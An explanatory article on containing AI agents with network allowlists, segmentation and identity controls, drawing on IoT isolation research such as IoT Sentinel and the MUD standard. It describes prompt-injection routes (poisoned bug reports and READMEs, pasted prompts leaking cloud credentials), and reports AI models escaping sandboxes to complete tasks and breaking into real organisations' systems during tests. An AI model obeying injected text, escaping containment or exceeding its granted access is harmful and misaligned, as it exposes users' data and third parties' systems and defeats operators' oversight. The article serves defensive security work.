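# Network allowlists and segmentation for AI agents: what carries over from isolating IoT devices

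## Insecure devices, compromised agents and the idea of containment

An allowlist names the only destinations a machine may contact, or the only actions it may take, and the network or the software around the machine blocks everything else. Segmentation divides a network into parts so that an intruder who takes over a machine in one part cannot directly reach the machines in another. Network administrators use the two together to contain the cheap connected devices known as the Internet of Things (IoT), such as cameras, thermostats, light bulbs and door locks. Companies that build AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, fetching web pages and sending messages, now place the same kind of restrictions on their products. In both cases, an attacker may one day control the device or agent being contained. The cases differ in how much anyone can know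 in advance about what the device or agent will legitimately need to do.

### Devices that nobody patches

A fixed-function device is a networked device built for one or a few purposes. The example throughout is a networked camera. It sends video to its maker's cloud service, sets its clock, occasionally downloads new firmware, and does little else over its lifetime.

Such devices often have security flaws that tend to go unfixed, for reasons Miettinen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) gave in *IOT SENTINEL*. Many makers are household-appliance firms with no particular expertise in computer security. They reuse software components across models, so one flaw can affect a whole range of products. A considerable number of devices rely on private keys (secret numbers meant to protect a connection) that anyone can look up. Patches would fix much of this, but makers often cannot reach the owners,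 who never registered their devices, or are unwilling to write the patches in time. Most owners lack the skill or inclination to install patches, or have forgotten that the device is there.

The brownfield approach therefore means putting protection around insecure equipment that is already in place. The term comes from construction, where a brownfield site already has something standing on it. Evidence from 2016 cannot show how many devices have such flaws today, but the approach is justified as long as some do and their owners cannot fix them.

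In a home or small office, the gateway router is the natural place to protect devices because their internet traffic passes through it. IoT Sentinel, a system built by Miettinen and colleagues, recognises each device's type and chooses rules for the router to enforce. It splits the network in two and keeps vulnerable devices in an untrusted part, strictly isolated from everything else. It also filters traffic by protocol or destination to hinder an attacker while still letting the camera work. Blocking incoming traffic keeps an attacker from reaching the flaw, while blocking egress, the traffic that leaves a device or network, keeps a hijacked camera from sending out footage or passwords. The isolation matters because an infected phone on the same Wi-Fi could otherwise find the camera and open a path to it for a remote attacker.

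A camera with its own mobile-data connection can bypass all of these controls because that mobile traffic never touches the router. For such devices, Miettinen and colleagues could only offer a notice telling the owner to remove them. An ordinary camera's list of permitted destinations can be short and change little for years. Its maker can publish the list as a signed file under the Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) standard.

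### How an AI agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text; by itself it cannot open a file. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. An ordinary program gives the model a task and descriptions of the available tools. The model produces a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or fetching a page. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next tool call based on all the text so far, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or someone stops it.

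Some tools come with the agent. Others come from tool servers, separate programs that offer tools to an agent, often through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server might give the agent access to a company's database or calendar. It may run on the user's machine or on someone else's, and the difference is important according to *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A user can read the code of a local tool and keep it at a fixed version, but the operator of a remote tool can change what it does after the user has approved it.

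The counterpart to the camera is a coding agent that fixes bugs reported in a public issue tracker, a web page where anyone with an account can report problems with a project's software. If someone reports that the program crashes on certain dates, the agent reads the report and copies the project's code into a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can use. It follows a link in the report to an error log, looks up the documentation of a date library, downloads a newer version, runs the tests and submits a proposed fix. It needs credentials for the site that hosts the code and access to several other sites, some of which nobody could have listed in advance.

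### How an agent comes to act for an attacker

A compromised agent is one that acts for an attacker. The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's interest. This can happen because the user's request and the stranger's bug report both reach the model as text, and the model has only its training and the context to tell which parts to obey. The coding agent could find hostile text in a bug report, in a page that the report links to, or in the project's own files. Anthropic gives the example of a poisoned README, the introductory file of a code project. The file passes malware checks and still carries its instructions to the model, through a connector that may itself be sound.

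Malicious code is the older route to compromising an agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, its coding agent, including three that involved code running before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, opening a downloaded project would have run commands that an attacker had placed in its settings, because Claude Code read the settings before asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code read the settings after asking.

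An attacker can also go through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague to ask for help with what looked like routine work, with a prompt ready to paste. The setup steps included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Over 25 runs of that prompt, Claude sent them 24 times. The model's defences check for text that departs from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the text. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, through file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach and egress controls that block the transfer whatever the reason for it.

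A compromise can also outlast the session. Agents increasingly keep memory files and working folders between runs, and an injected instruction saved in one of them comes back every time the agent starts.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers now publish measured attack success rates, and these have dropped quickly. VentureBeat took its figures from Anthropic's system card of 5 February 2026, which reports the developer's tests of a model. In one test setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In May, Anthropic reported success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% on single attempts and around 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed so far. Those results came from a benchmark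 by Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for testing AI systems by attacking them. The February and May tests differ, so comparing their results does not reliably measure progress.

Later models do better still. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, gave a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. This is the published result closest to the bug-fixing agent's situation. Anthropic described Mythos 5's result on a Gray Swan benchmark as the lowest yet seen, and by September was calling Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external test of injections hidden in third-party content.

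OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) compares the model's resistance to attacks with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. On OpenAI's own automated test of injections in third-party content, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%.

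Astra's 8.5 and Opus 4.7's 5 or 6 don't justify ranking Astra lower, because the attacks and the number of attempts differed. Neither figure estimates how often agents fall to injection in ordinary use, where most of what they read contains no attack. The figures matter because an attacker can keep trying, and posting a hundred bug reports takes little effort. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attempts are independent, then a hundred attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured figure for Opus 4.7 is a little lower, so either the attempts are not independent or the true success rate per attempt is below one in a thousand.

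Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (22 September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in it. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), resistance improved for web pages and tools and got worse for text that staff paste in themselves, which is the route the February exercise used. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, also reported gains in Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller, cheaper model for quick, repetitive work. All these figures predate the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out on 9 November.

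### Limiting reach

In August 2025 the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). More than a year later, their success rates are far lower but still not zero. Anthropic does not expect them to reach zero, reasoning that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss an attack.

The camera's flaw is a mistake in its code that a patch would fix if someone installed it. Agent developers update their models often, but they have no patch for prompt injection because the weakness is a tendency of the whole model rather than an error in specific lines of code. In both cases, network operators cannot rule out that an attacker will take control, but they can still limit the machine's reach, meaning the systems and data it can read, change or send to.

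Containment is still worthwhile at a rate of 0.1% and falling, because agents' access has grown. Anthropic divides the risk into two parts, how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and reports that training has reduced the likelihood while the possible damage keeps growing. A year before the article, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 that level of access was routine.

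The other way to limit damage is to have a person approve each action. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention to each as the number of requests grew. The company has therefore put most of its effort into containment, meaning sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers sealed off from the real one) and egress controls. Egress controls often use a proxy, which receives the agent's outgoing requests and forwards or refuses them, filling the same role as the router in the camera example.

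A camera is easier to restrict than an agent because its purpose fixes its traffic, so a connection to an unfamiliar address is itself a reason for alarm. An agent's traffic depends on its task and on what it reads. The coding agent may contact an unfamiliar address because a bug report links to a useful error log or because the report contains a prompt injection, and the two can look the same on the network. An allowlist as short as the camera's would leave the agent unable to fix many bugs, but one long enough for any bug would include places where an attacker can collect stolen data.

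Agents also find ways around obstacles, whereas a thermostat that cannot reach its server does not look for another route. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved.

### The harms to judge against

How strong containment has to be depends on what it has to stop. Miettinen and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to steal data, credentials or keys, use one device against others, or feed false information into the network. The Gray Swan attacks on Astra aimed at data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised financial transactions. With harm to outsiders added, these aims can be grouped into four.

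Data theft is the simplest harm. A hijacked camera can send out footage or a password, and the coding agent can send out private source code or the credentials it uses to submit fixes.

An attacker can also spread to other systems. An attacker who controls the camera can move on to a laptop on the same network, and one who controls the coding agent might reach an internal database or the server that builds the company's software.

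A compromised device or agent can also harm people who never installed it. A camera can join thousands of others in flooding a stranger's website with traffic, and an agent can do much more. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which a Claude model under test reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No attacker was steering the models in these tests, so the incidents don't indicate how often an injection would lead to such a break-in, but they do show that an agent with a route to the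 internet can carry one out.

The last harm is damage inside systems that the device or agent is allowed to use. The camera can do little here beyond, for example, showing false pictures in its owner's app, but an agent can do much more. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies in which researchers played the attacker, describes agents that obeyed people other than their owners, modified files and consumed computing resources without control. An agent can do much of this without contacting a forbidden address. The coding agent, for example, has permission to propose changes to the project, and a harmful change goes to the same code host, over the same connection and with the same credentials, as a legitimate fix.

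## Deciding which rules apply to which device or agent

A router must identify a device as a camera before it can apply a camera's rules. Few owners will enter that information by hand, so Miettinen and colleagues designed IoT Sentinel to identify a device's type from its traffic. An AI agent's operator usually knows which agent is running, but that is much less helpful for predicting what the agent will need than knowing a device's type is for predicting what the device will need.

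### Recognising a device from its first packets

IoT Sentinel defines a device type as a combination of make, model and software version. The version matters because an update may fix a flaw, so a camera counts as a different type after a patch. A gateway, which is the home's router with extra software, monitors the traffic. A remote service, which an outside company would run for many homes, identifies the device types.

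When an unfamiliar MAC address (the number that identifies a network card) appears, the gateway records the packets that the device sends while its owner sets it up. Setup traffic is useful to record because each maker has its own setup procedure, which the device follows in much the same order every time. The gateway stops recording when the packet rate drops.

It then describes each packet by 23 features. Sixteen are yes-or-no entries for protocols, such as whether the packet is part of a domain name lookup or a time request. Two cover optional fields in the packet's header, and two give the packet's size and whether it carries raw data. One numbers the destination addresses in the order the device first contacts them. This captures how many destinations the device contacts, and in what order, without identifying them. The last two give the broad class of the source and destination ports,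 which direct traffic to particular services on a machine. None of the features requires reading a packet's contents, so the method also works on encrypted traffic.

The full fingerprint is the sequence of these descriptions, minus consecutive repeats. Its length varies, but standard classifiers need inputs of a fixed length. The system therefore also makes a short fingerprint from the first 12 unique packets, which gives 12 × 23 = 276 numbers, padded with zeros if the device sent fewer than 12 unique packets.

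The service runs the short fingerprint through a separate classifier for each known device type. Each classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether the fingerprint belongs to that type. The service can add a new type by training one more forest, without changing the others. If no forest finds a match, the service can treat the device's type as unknown, whereas a single classifier choosing among all the known types would have to pick one of them.

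Often several forests accept the same fingerprint. In the researchers' test this happened 55% of the time, with two to five candidate types. The service then compares the full fingerprint with five stored examples of each candidate type. For each comparison, it counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring packets needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. It adds up the results for each type and chooses the type with the lowest total.

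### Three levels of isolation

Once it has a type, the service looks for reported vulnerabilities in public databases and sends the gateway one of three isolation levels.

| Level | Which devices get it | Local devices within reach | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Types the service does not recognise | Others in the untrusted part of the network | None |
| Restricted | Types with reported vulnerabilities | Others in the untrusted part | Only listed addresses, such as the maker's cloud service |
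| Trusted | Recognised types with no reported vulnerabilities | Others in the trusted part | Unrestricted |

Only the restricted level uses an allowlist. A camera whose flaws nobody has reported yet would get the trusted level, which allows full internet access. Devices in the untrusted part of the network can reach each other, so a hijacked camera there can still attack a vulnerable thermostat. Miettinen and colleagues built and measured the identification and enforcement but only sketched the vulnerability lookup, so their results do not show how often a device would be assigned the right level.

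A device's type determines which rules apply to it, and the gateway attaches each rule to the device's MAC address. Because one device could copy another's address, the gateway also gives every device its own Wi-Fi key, which makes impersonation harder.

### How well the fingerprints worked

The researchers tested 27 types of consumer device on sale in Europe in early 2016, including cameras, smart plugs, bathroom scales and a kettle. They set up each one 20 times, with a factory reset after each round, which gave 540 fingerprints. They trained the classifiers on nine-tenths of the fingerprints and tested them on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested every fingerprint.

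The system identified the right type 81.5% of the time, compared with 3.7% for random guessing. It was right more than 95% of the time for 17 types but only about half the time for the other ten.

Those ten fall into four groups of very similar products, and the system mixed up devices within each group: four D-Link devices, two TP-Link plugs, two Edimax plugs, and a coffee machine and kettle from the same maker. Three of the D-Link devices (a water sensor, a siren and a motion sensor) have identical hardware and firmware. Products this similar probably share their flaws, so they should get the same isolation level even if the service mistakes one for another. If confusions within these groups count as correct, the overall figure rises to about 99%.

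The test used only device types that the classifiers had trained on, so the 81.5% does not measure how reliably the service would reject unfamiliar devices, a harder task that the strict level depends on. The method also assumes that a device is uncompromised when it first connects. The researchers expected standby traffic to be just as recognisable for devices that are already installed, which are most of the devices in a brownfield home, but they had not yet checked.

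Identification and filtering added little delay. Identification took about 158 milliseconds on average, nearly all of it spent on breaking ties, while the owner needed a minute or two to finish the setup. Filtering added 0.1 to 0.7 milliseconds to delays of roughly 15 to 29 milliseconds when the gateway was a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap single-board computer.

### Why an agent's type does not predict its traffic

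Knowing a device's type helps an administrator identify its known flaws and predict what it will need to contact. An agent's product name and version number still help identify known flaws. For example, an administrator could use the version number to find every copy of Claude Code that still has the start-up bugs described earlier. But prompt injection works on every current model some of the time, so no agent would qualify as trusted under IoT Sentinel's criterion, and every recognised agent would be restricted.

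The restricted level needs a list of addresses, which can't be determined from an agent's type. The same product, with the same model and tools, can fix a date bug at ten o'clock and answer its user's email at eleven. A fingerprint of its first 12 packets might well identify the product, since a program tends to start up the same way each time, but it would reveal little about what the agent does later in the day.

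### What a rule could attach to instead

Anthropic sets some rules by product. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, which developers run on their own machines, has a sandbox that allows writing only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine. The choice of isolation depended largely on the user, because a developer can usually judge whether a command is dangerous, but an office worker shouldn't have to. A rule for a whole product can therefore determine how strong the isolation is and who may make exceptions, but it's a poor basis for a list of allowed addresses.

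A deployment, meaning one installation of an agent for one purpose, is narrower. An agent that only fixes bugs in one project is much more like a camera than a general assistant is. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes a registry in which every agent has an entry stating its purpose, owner, permitted tools and level of risk, and a person decides whether to admit the agent. The entry serves the same purpose as a device type, but someone writes it in advance, so nobody has to infer it.

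An agent could instead inherit its user's permissions. This takes no work, because those permissions already exist. But an agent fixing a date bug needs only the company's code, and if the developer can read the payroll system, the agent could read it too. There may also be no single user to inherit from. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) points out that one agent can act for many people at the same time.

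Assigning rules by task best matches what an agent needs, if someone can say where the task begins and ends and what it will involve. Even then, the access may be hard to specify. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to establish least privilege, which means granting only the access a job requires, when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. One response is to make an allowlist for a particular task, which a later section discusses.

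A session is easier to handle because software can tell when it starts and stops. It can stand in for a task as long as the user sticks to one kind of work. Suppose the coding agent reads a bug report containing a prompt injection, and the user then asks it to go through some email in the same session. The agent now has access to the mailbox while the hostile text is still in the model's input. Starting a new session for the email avoids this, unless the injection has reached a memory file.

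Agents can also start other agents. The coding agent might have a sub-agent read the linked error log and report back. Separate rules make sense here because the sub-agent needs the web but no credentials, while the main agent needs credentials to submit the fix and can leave much of its web reading to the sub-agent. Anthropic sees a benefit in this arrangement, since the sub-agent can return structured facts instead of raw text. It also sees a danger that the main agent will trust the report more than it would trust the web page, which would give any injection that survives into the report more influence than it had on the page.

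The smallest unit a network rule can apply to is the individual program that opens a connection. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox, works this way. In an example from NVIDIA (2026), the installers pip and uv may contact PyPI, the public index of Python packages, while the Claude program and GitHub's command-line tool may contact GitHub, and neither pair may contact the other's destination. An installer does one job and contacts few places, so it is the program in an agent's sandbox most like a single-purpose IoT device such as a camera. The comparison doesn't fit a web browser or the Python interpreter, because what they contact depends on what the agent does with them.

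According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a rule can allow a connection based on either the program that makes it or an ancestor, meaning a program further up the chain that launched it. A coding agent launches nearly everything that runs in its sandbox. If a rule lets the agent's own program contact GitHub, it would seem to let an installer launched by the agent do so too, which undoes part of the separation in the example.

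An operator can combine these. The registry entry for a deployment can set an outer limit, each session can get a narrower set of permissions within that limit, and the sandbox can divide those permissions among programs. A connection then has to be allowed at all three levels. For the coding agent, the deployment and session rules probably provide most of the restriction, since so much of what it runs is general-purpose.

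### How to tell which agent is asking

Agents are easier to identify than cameras and other IoT devices because the operator launches each agent and can label it, while a gateway has to infer a device's type from its behaviour. If each agent runs in its own sandbox, the operator can attribute all traffic from that sandbox to that agent without fingerprinting it.

Inside a company, the label can be a workload identity, a credential that belongs to a running program rather than to a person. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a common standard for this. Infosys explains that the program presents evidence of the code it was built from, the platform it runs on and the system that launched it. A service checks this evidence and issues a short-lived identity document, so nobody has to store a long-lived secret in the program's files. The Coalition for Secure AI would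 bind an agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, and check both again at every critical operation.

A simpler method is to give each session its own token, a string that a program presents with its requests to show that it has permission. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights for that session. An administrator who suspects a compromise can cancel the token without locking out the user.

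OpenShell identifies programs as well as sandboxes. According to NVIDIA, it gets a program's location from the operating system's kernel and ignores the name the program gives itself. The first time a program runs, OpenShell also computes its hash, a short value that changes if the file changes, and it refuses connections if a later hash differs. This catches a program that an attacker swaps during a session, but not one that was already malicious when it first ran. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a wider package that NVIDIA added around OpenShell in September, with optional hardware monitoring.

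None of these methods detects a prompt injection. After reading one in a bug report, the coding agent still runs the same code and model in the same sandbox, holds the same token and calls the same programs. A camera hijacked after setup likewise keeps its MAC address and Wi-Fi key. Identity only determines which rules apply, so those rules must be strict enough to limit an agent that an attacker already controls.

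### Agents that act as their users or start other agents

The operator loses its advantage when an agent uses a person's identity. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their passwords or run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The company's records then attribute the agent's actions to the employee. An outside shop or bank may have no way to tell that it is dealing with an agent. The home router can't distinguish the agent from the user either, because an agent on a laptop shares the laptop's MAC address. Any rule strict enough for the agent would also apply to the person using the laptop.

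Fixed keys make this worse. Many online services issue an API key, a string that lets a program use the service, and accept requests from anyone who presents it. Agents carry these keys between tools and networks, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key often gives access to the whole service and can't be limited to part of it. NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work only with the intended service. It also recommends making the sender prove that it holds a matching secret, so that a stolen token is useless by itself.

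In a chain of agents, each agent should pass on no more authority than it has, and preferably less. Standards for this are still in development. In an example from Microsoft's documentation for its agent-governance toolkit, an agent tries to open an issue on GitHub. The toolkit checks the agent's identity, compares a trust score with a threshold, checks the policy for GitHub's address, and confirms that the parent agent delegated the right to create issues and nothing broader. OpenShell then separately checks the destination and the program. According to the same documentation, the toolkit's sidecar, a helper program that runs beside the agent, does not yet intercept tool calls automatically.

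Whether an agent should have its own identity or count as an extension of its user is still an open question. Anthropic suggests the answer may be a blend of the two. NIST's August post leans towards separate identities, with each agent holding its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. This looks like the better default, because an administrator can restrict or shut off the agent without changing the user's access, and the records show which of them acted.

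### NIST's project on agent identity

The same institute is trying to turn this into practical guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). A concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, proposes applying existing identity standards such as SPIFFE to agents and building a working example in the centre's laboratories. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, whether its permissions can change when it gains a new tool, and whether a user is entitled to see the data an agent has combined from several sources.

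The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the centre has published a summary of the comments. In November, the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still listed the project as soliciting comments. NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the August post's series in October.

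The project currently covers only agents inside organisations, where administrators control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues say later work may cover agents from untrusted outside sources and agents that individuals run for themselves. This scope excludes most households, the setting for which Miettinen and colleagues designed IoT Sentinel.

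## How device allowlists are written and how often they break devices

Once a router has recognised a camera, it needs a list of what that model may contact. The camera's maker is best placed to write the list because it chose the servers and wrote the software. Most makers have not done so, and researchers have tried to write the lists themselves by recording devices' traffic or analysing their source code. When researchers enforced such lists on real products, some products, including ones as simple as a thermostat, lost functions.

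### How the MUD standard works

*Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) defines the format of a MUD file and how a network finds and applies it. The document is RFC 8520 from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

When the camera joins a network, it sends the web address of its MUD file in its request for a network address, in an announcement to the nearest switch, or in a certificate that its maker installed at the factory. The router or switch forwards the web address to a MUD manager, a program that can run on the router or elsewhere on the network. The manager downloads the file and its signature, usually from the maker's server, and checks the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the file. If the check fails, the manager must stop until an administrator approves the file. The manager may also ask for approval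 before admitting an unfamiliar type of device. It then turns the file into access rules and installs them on the switch or router closest to the camera. When the camera disconnects, the network removes the rules.

A MUD file identifies internet services by domain name and nearby machines by broad class, such as "devices from the same manufacturer", because a maker cannot know the addresses on each customer's network and cloud services often change theirs. The manager translates these names and classes into current addresses. It also checks periodically for a new version of the file, so a maker that adds a server can update the list for every customer.

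Lear and colleagues use the example of a light bulb that its owner can control from a phone through a server on the internet. The bulb has no reason to contact a news site, a printer or the refrigerator. A sample file in the standard lists a single server and the port for encrypted web traffic. One rule lets the bulb send data to that server, and another lets the server reply. Both apply only to connections that the bulb opens, so the server can't open one to the bulb. The network blocks everything else by default, apart from domain name lookups and time checks through local services.

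### Limits that the standard sets for itself

Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers from MUD because manufacturers can't foresee what owners will do with them. They also say that MUD alone is not enough for devices that have only a few uses but very broad communication patterns. The bug-fixing agent runs on a general-purpose computer and also has very broad communication patterns.

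A MUD file is also only a suggestion, which the network's administrator can change or ignore. The standard is mainly meant to protect devices from attack, and protection against a hijacked device is a possible extra. One reason is that a hijacked camera could announce the web address of another product's file and gain that product's access. The factory certificate prevents this, but *SoK* (Feraudo, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) examined three prototypes and found that none supported it. The standard has no built-in way to authenticate an address that arrives without a certificate, so *FIDEM* (2026) proposes another way to tie a file to the right device.

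### Why few makers publish MUD files

A 2020 survey cited in *Closing the Loop* (2026) found that most commercial device makers did not publish MUD files. *From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, September 2026) still described MUD adoption as limited.

Part of the problem, as Lear and colleagues noted in the standard itself, is that developers have no reason to describe a device to the network unless the network would otherwise refuse it access. A home router that refused every device without a MUD file would refuse nearly everything its owner bought. Makers therefore lose nothing by omitting the file, and router companies have little reason to support a format that few devices use.

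*Securing Small-Business and Home Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (Montgomery, Polk and colleagues, 2021) describes four working MUD networks that NIST and its industry partners built in a laboratory, but notes that compatible devices and network equipment were not yet widely available. The prototypes that Feraudo and colleagues tried were awkward to use. Cisco's required an operator to configure domain name lookups by hand and restart the MUD manager after every change. An open-source alternative needed a router that could run particular software, and it had no rules to stop an attacker moving from one device to another inside the home.

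Writing the file is also harder than the light bulb example suggests. According to Lotto and colleagues, different teams at a large manufacturer may know the firmware, the cloud service and the network, and someone has to gather what they know again for each model and software version.

### Rules from observed traffic

Someone can write an allowlist without the maker's help by recording what a device does and allowing only that. *Clear as MUD* (Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2018) introduced MUDgee, a tool that turns a recording of a device's traffic into a MUD file. It replays the recording through a simulated network switch and logs the protocol and port of each connection and which side opened it. It then uses the device's own name lookups to replace numeric addresses with domain names, and writes a rule allowing each kind of connection. For an air-quality monitor, the resulting file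 listed four of the maker's servers, a public time service and two name-lookup servers.

In *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles*, Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 consumer devices over six months and reported that 22 needed only a short, fixed set of rules. A blood pressure monitor, for instance, looked up one domain name and sent its readings there.

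Some cameras were much harder to restrict. Many let the owner's phone receive video directly from the camera, using a protocol that may have the camera connect to almost any address and port. MUDgee then has to allow all internet traffic of the type that carries such video. Other devices get addresses from their maker's servers without looking up any domain name. If a device contacts more than five such addresses on the same port, MUDgee allows every address on that port. In both cases, the MUD file does little to restrict where a hijacked device could send data.

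The Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, has no fixed list of destinations because its owner can keep adding skills. The researchers' Echo contacted a light bulb company's server to control a bulb, and an Australian news site when someone asked for it. Its maker could not have listed these destinations in advance. Feraudo and colleagues let a household add its own rules for such devices, but their router combined the owner's list with the maker's, so the owner could not block destinations the maker had allowed.

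Lotto and colleagues estimate that MUDgee needs four to six months to make a representative recording of a device's traffic. Even then, the recording may miss a firmware update, a backup server that the device contacts only when the main one fails, or a feature that nobody switched on. If an attacker already controls the device during the recording, the attacker's server can end up on the allowlist.

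Lotto and colleagues also calculated how likely a recording is to miss some of a device's communication. Suppose a device has 23 kinds of communication, each occurring independently, and the recording is long enough to have a 95% chance of capturing any one of them. The chance of capturing all 23 is 0.95²³, or about 31%. If one kind occurs a tenth as often as the others, the same recording has only about a 26% chance of capturing it, so the chance of capturing all 23 falls to 0.95²² × 0.26, or about 8%. (The paper gives this figure as 0.838, which is ten times too high.) On average, the recording would still capture more than 90% of the kinds, so a list can be nearly complete and still leave out the server that supplies security updates.

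### Rules from source code

AutoMUD, the tool that Lotto and colleagues built, searches a device's source code for parts that use the network, so it doesn't need to run the device. Language models then interpret what each part does, such as whether it opens connections or waits for them. Fixed checks discard anything without clear support in the code. The tool links each remaining rule to the lines that justify it, so a reviewer can see why the rule exists.

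The researchers tested AutoMUD on code from the Linux kernel and three common networking programs. Two of these, curl and wget, download files, and the third, OpenSSH, connects securely to other computers. AutoMUD matched the researchers' hand-made reference list exactly, with 23 kinds of communication and 92 rules. An average run took nearly ten hours. None of the three programs is the software of a fixed-function device. Since curl and wget download from whatever address a user supplies, their code determines the protocols and ports but not the destinations. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well AutoMUD would find the particular servers that a camera contacts.

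A correctly formatted file can also contain errors. In a second test, the researchers deliberately introduced five errors, including one that treated an internal code number in OpenSSH as a network port, and the resulting files still passed every format check. A separate language model, using only AutoMUD's records, found and corrected all five.

AutoMUD can miss communication that depends on outside libraries, on code the maker doesn't have, or on values set when the software is built. It can also include communication that a customer's device never uses, because source code often contains optional features and leftover test code. Only someone with the source code can run it, which for most products means the maker. It could reduce the work of writing a MUD file, but it wouldn't help a household whose camera maker no longer supports the camera.

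### What happened when researchers enforced the lists

In *Can Allowlists Capture the Variability of Home IoT Device Network Behavior?* (2024), He, Bryson and colleagues tested how well allowlists based on observed traffic work. They tried a total of 144 functions, such as changing a temperature or watching live video, across 24 popular products, including cameras, thermostats, plugs and speakers. In their US laboratory, they recorded which addresses each device contacted. At least a week later, after a factory reset, they blocked all other addresses and tried the functions again.

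The researchers wrote each allowlist at different levels of detail. A hostname, such as avs-alexa-6-na.amazon.com, identifies one service. A domain, such as amazon.com, covers every hostname that ends in it. The researchers also tried an intermediate level, using patterns that allow part of a hostname, usually a number, to vary.

With domain-level lists, five of the 24 products lost some functions on the same network and one stopped working. With hostname-level lists, ten were affected. The Wyze camera stopped working because it fetched live video from IP addresses without looking up a hostname, so the firewall could not match those addresses to its list.

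The researchers then registered the devices as German and sent their traffic through a VPN server in Germany so that it appeared to come from there. This affected 11 products with domain-level lists and 16 with hostname-level lists. A Xiaomi vacuum cleaner, for example, contacted a hostname beginning with "us" in the first test and one beginning with "de" in the second.

They also built lists from IoT Inspector, a collection of traffic from volunteers' homes. It contained data from 3,461 devices of the same 24 products, all recorded between April and July 2019. The researchers enforced these lists on their own devices between late 2021 and early 2023.

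| Source of the list | Hostnames | Patterns | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same device, same US network | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| Same device, through Germany | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Volunteers' devices, recorded in 2019 | 7 | 9 | 17 |

The table gives the number of products, out of 24, that kept all their tested functions. With domain-level lists from the volunteers' data, another five products mostly worked and two were useless. Those two were a Honeywell thermostat and an iHome switch, which had moved to new domains since 2019. Among the five that mostly worked, a Sonos speaker couldn't play a radio service that had not existed in 2019, and two products failed only during a factory reset, which few volunteers are likely to have done while recording.

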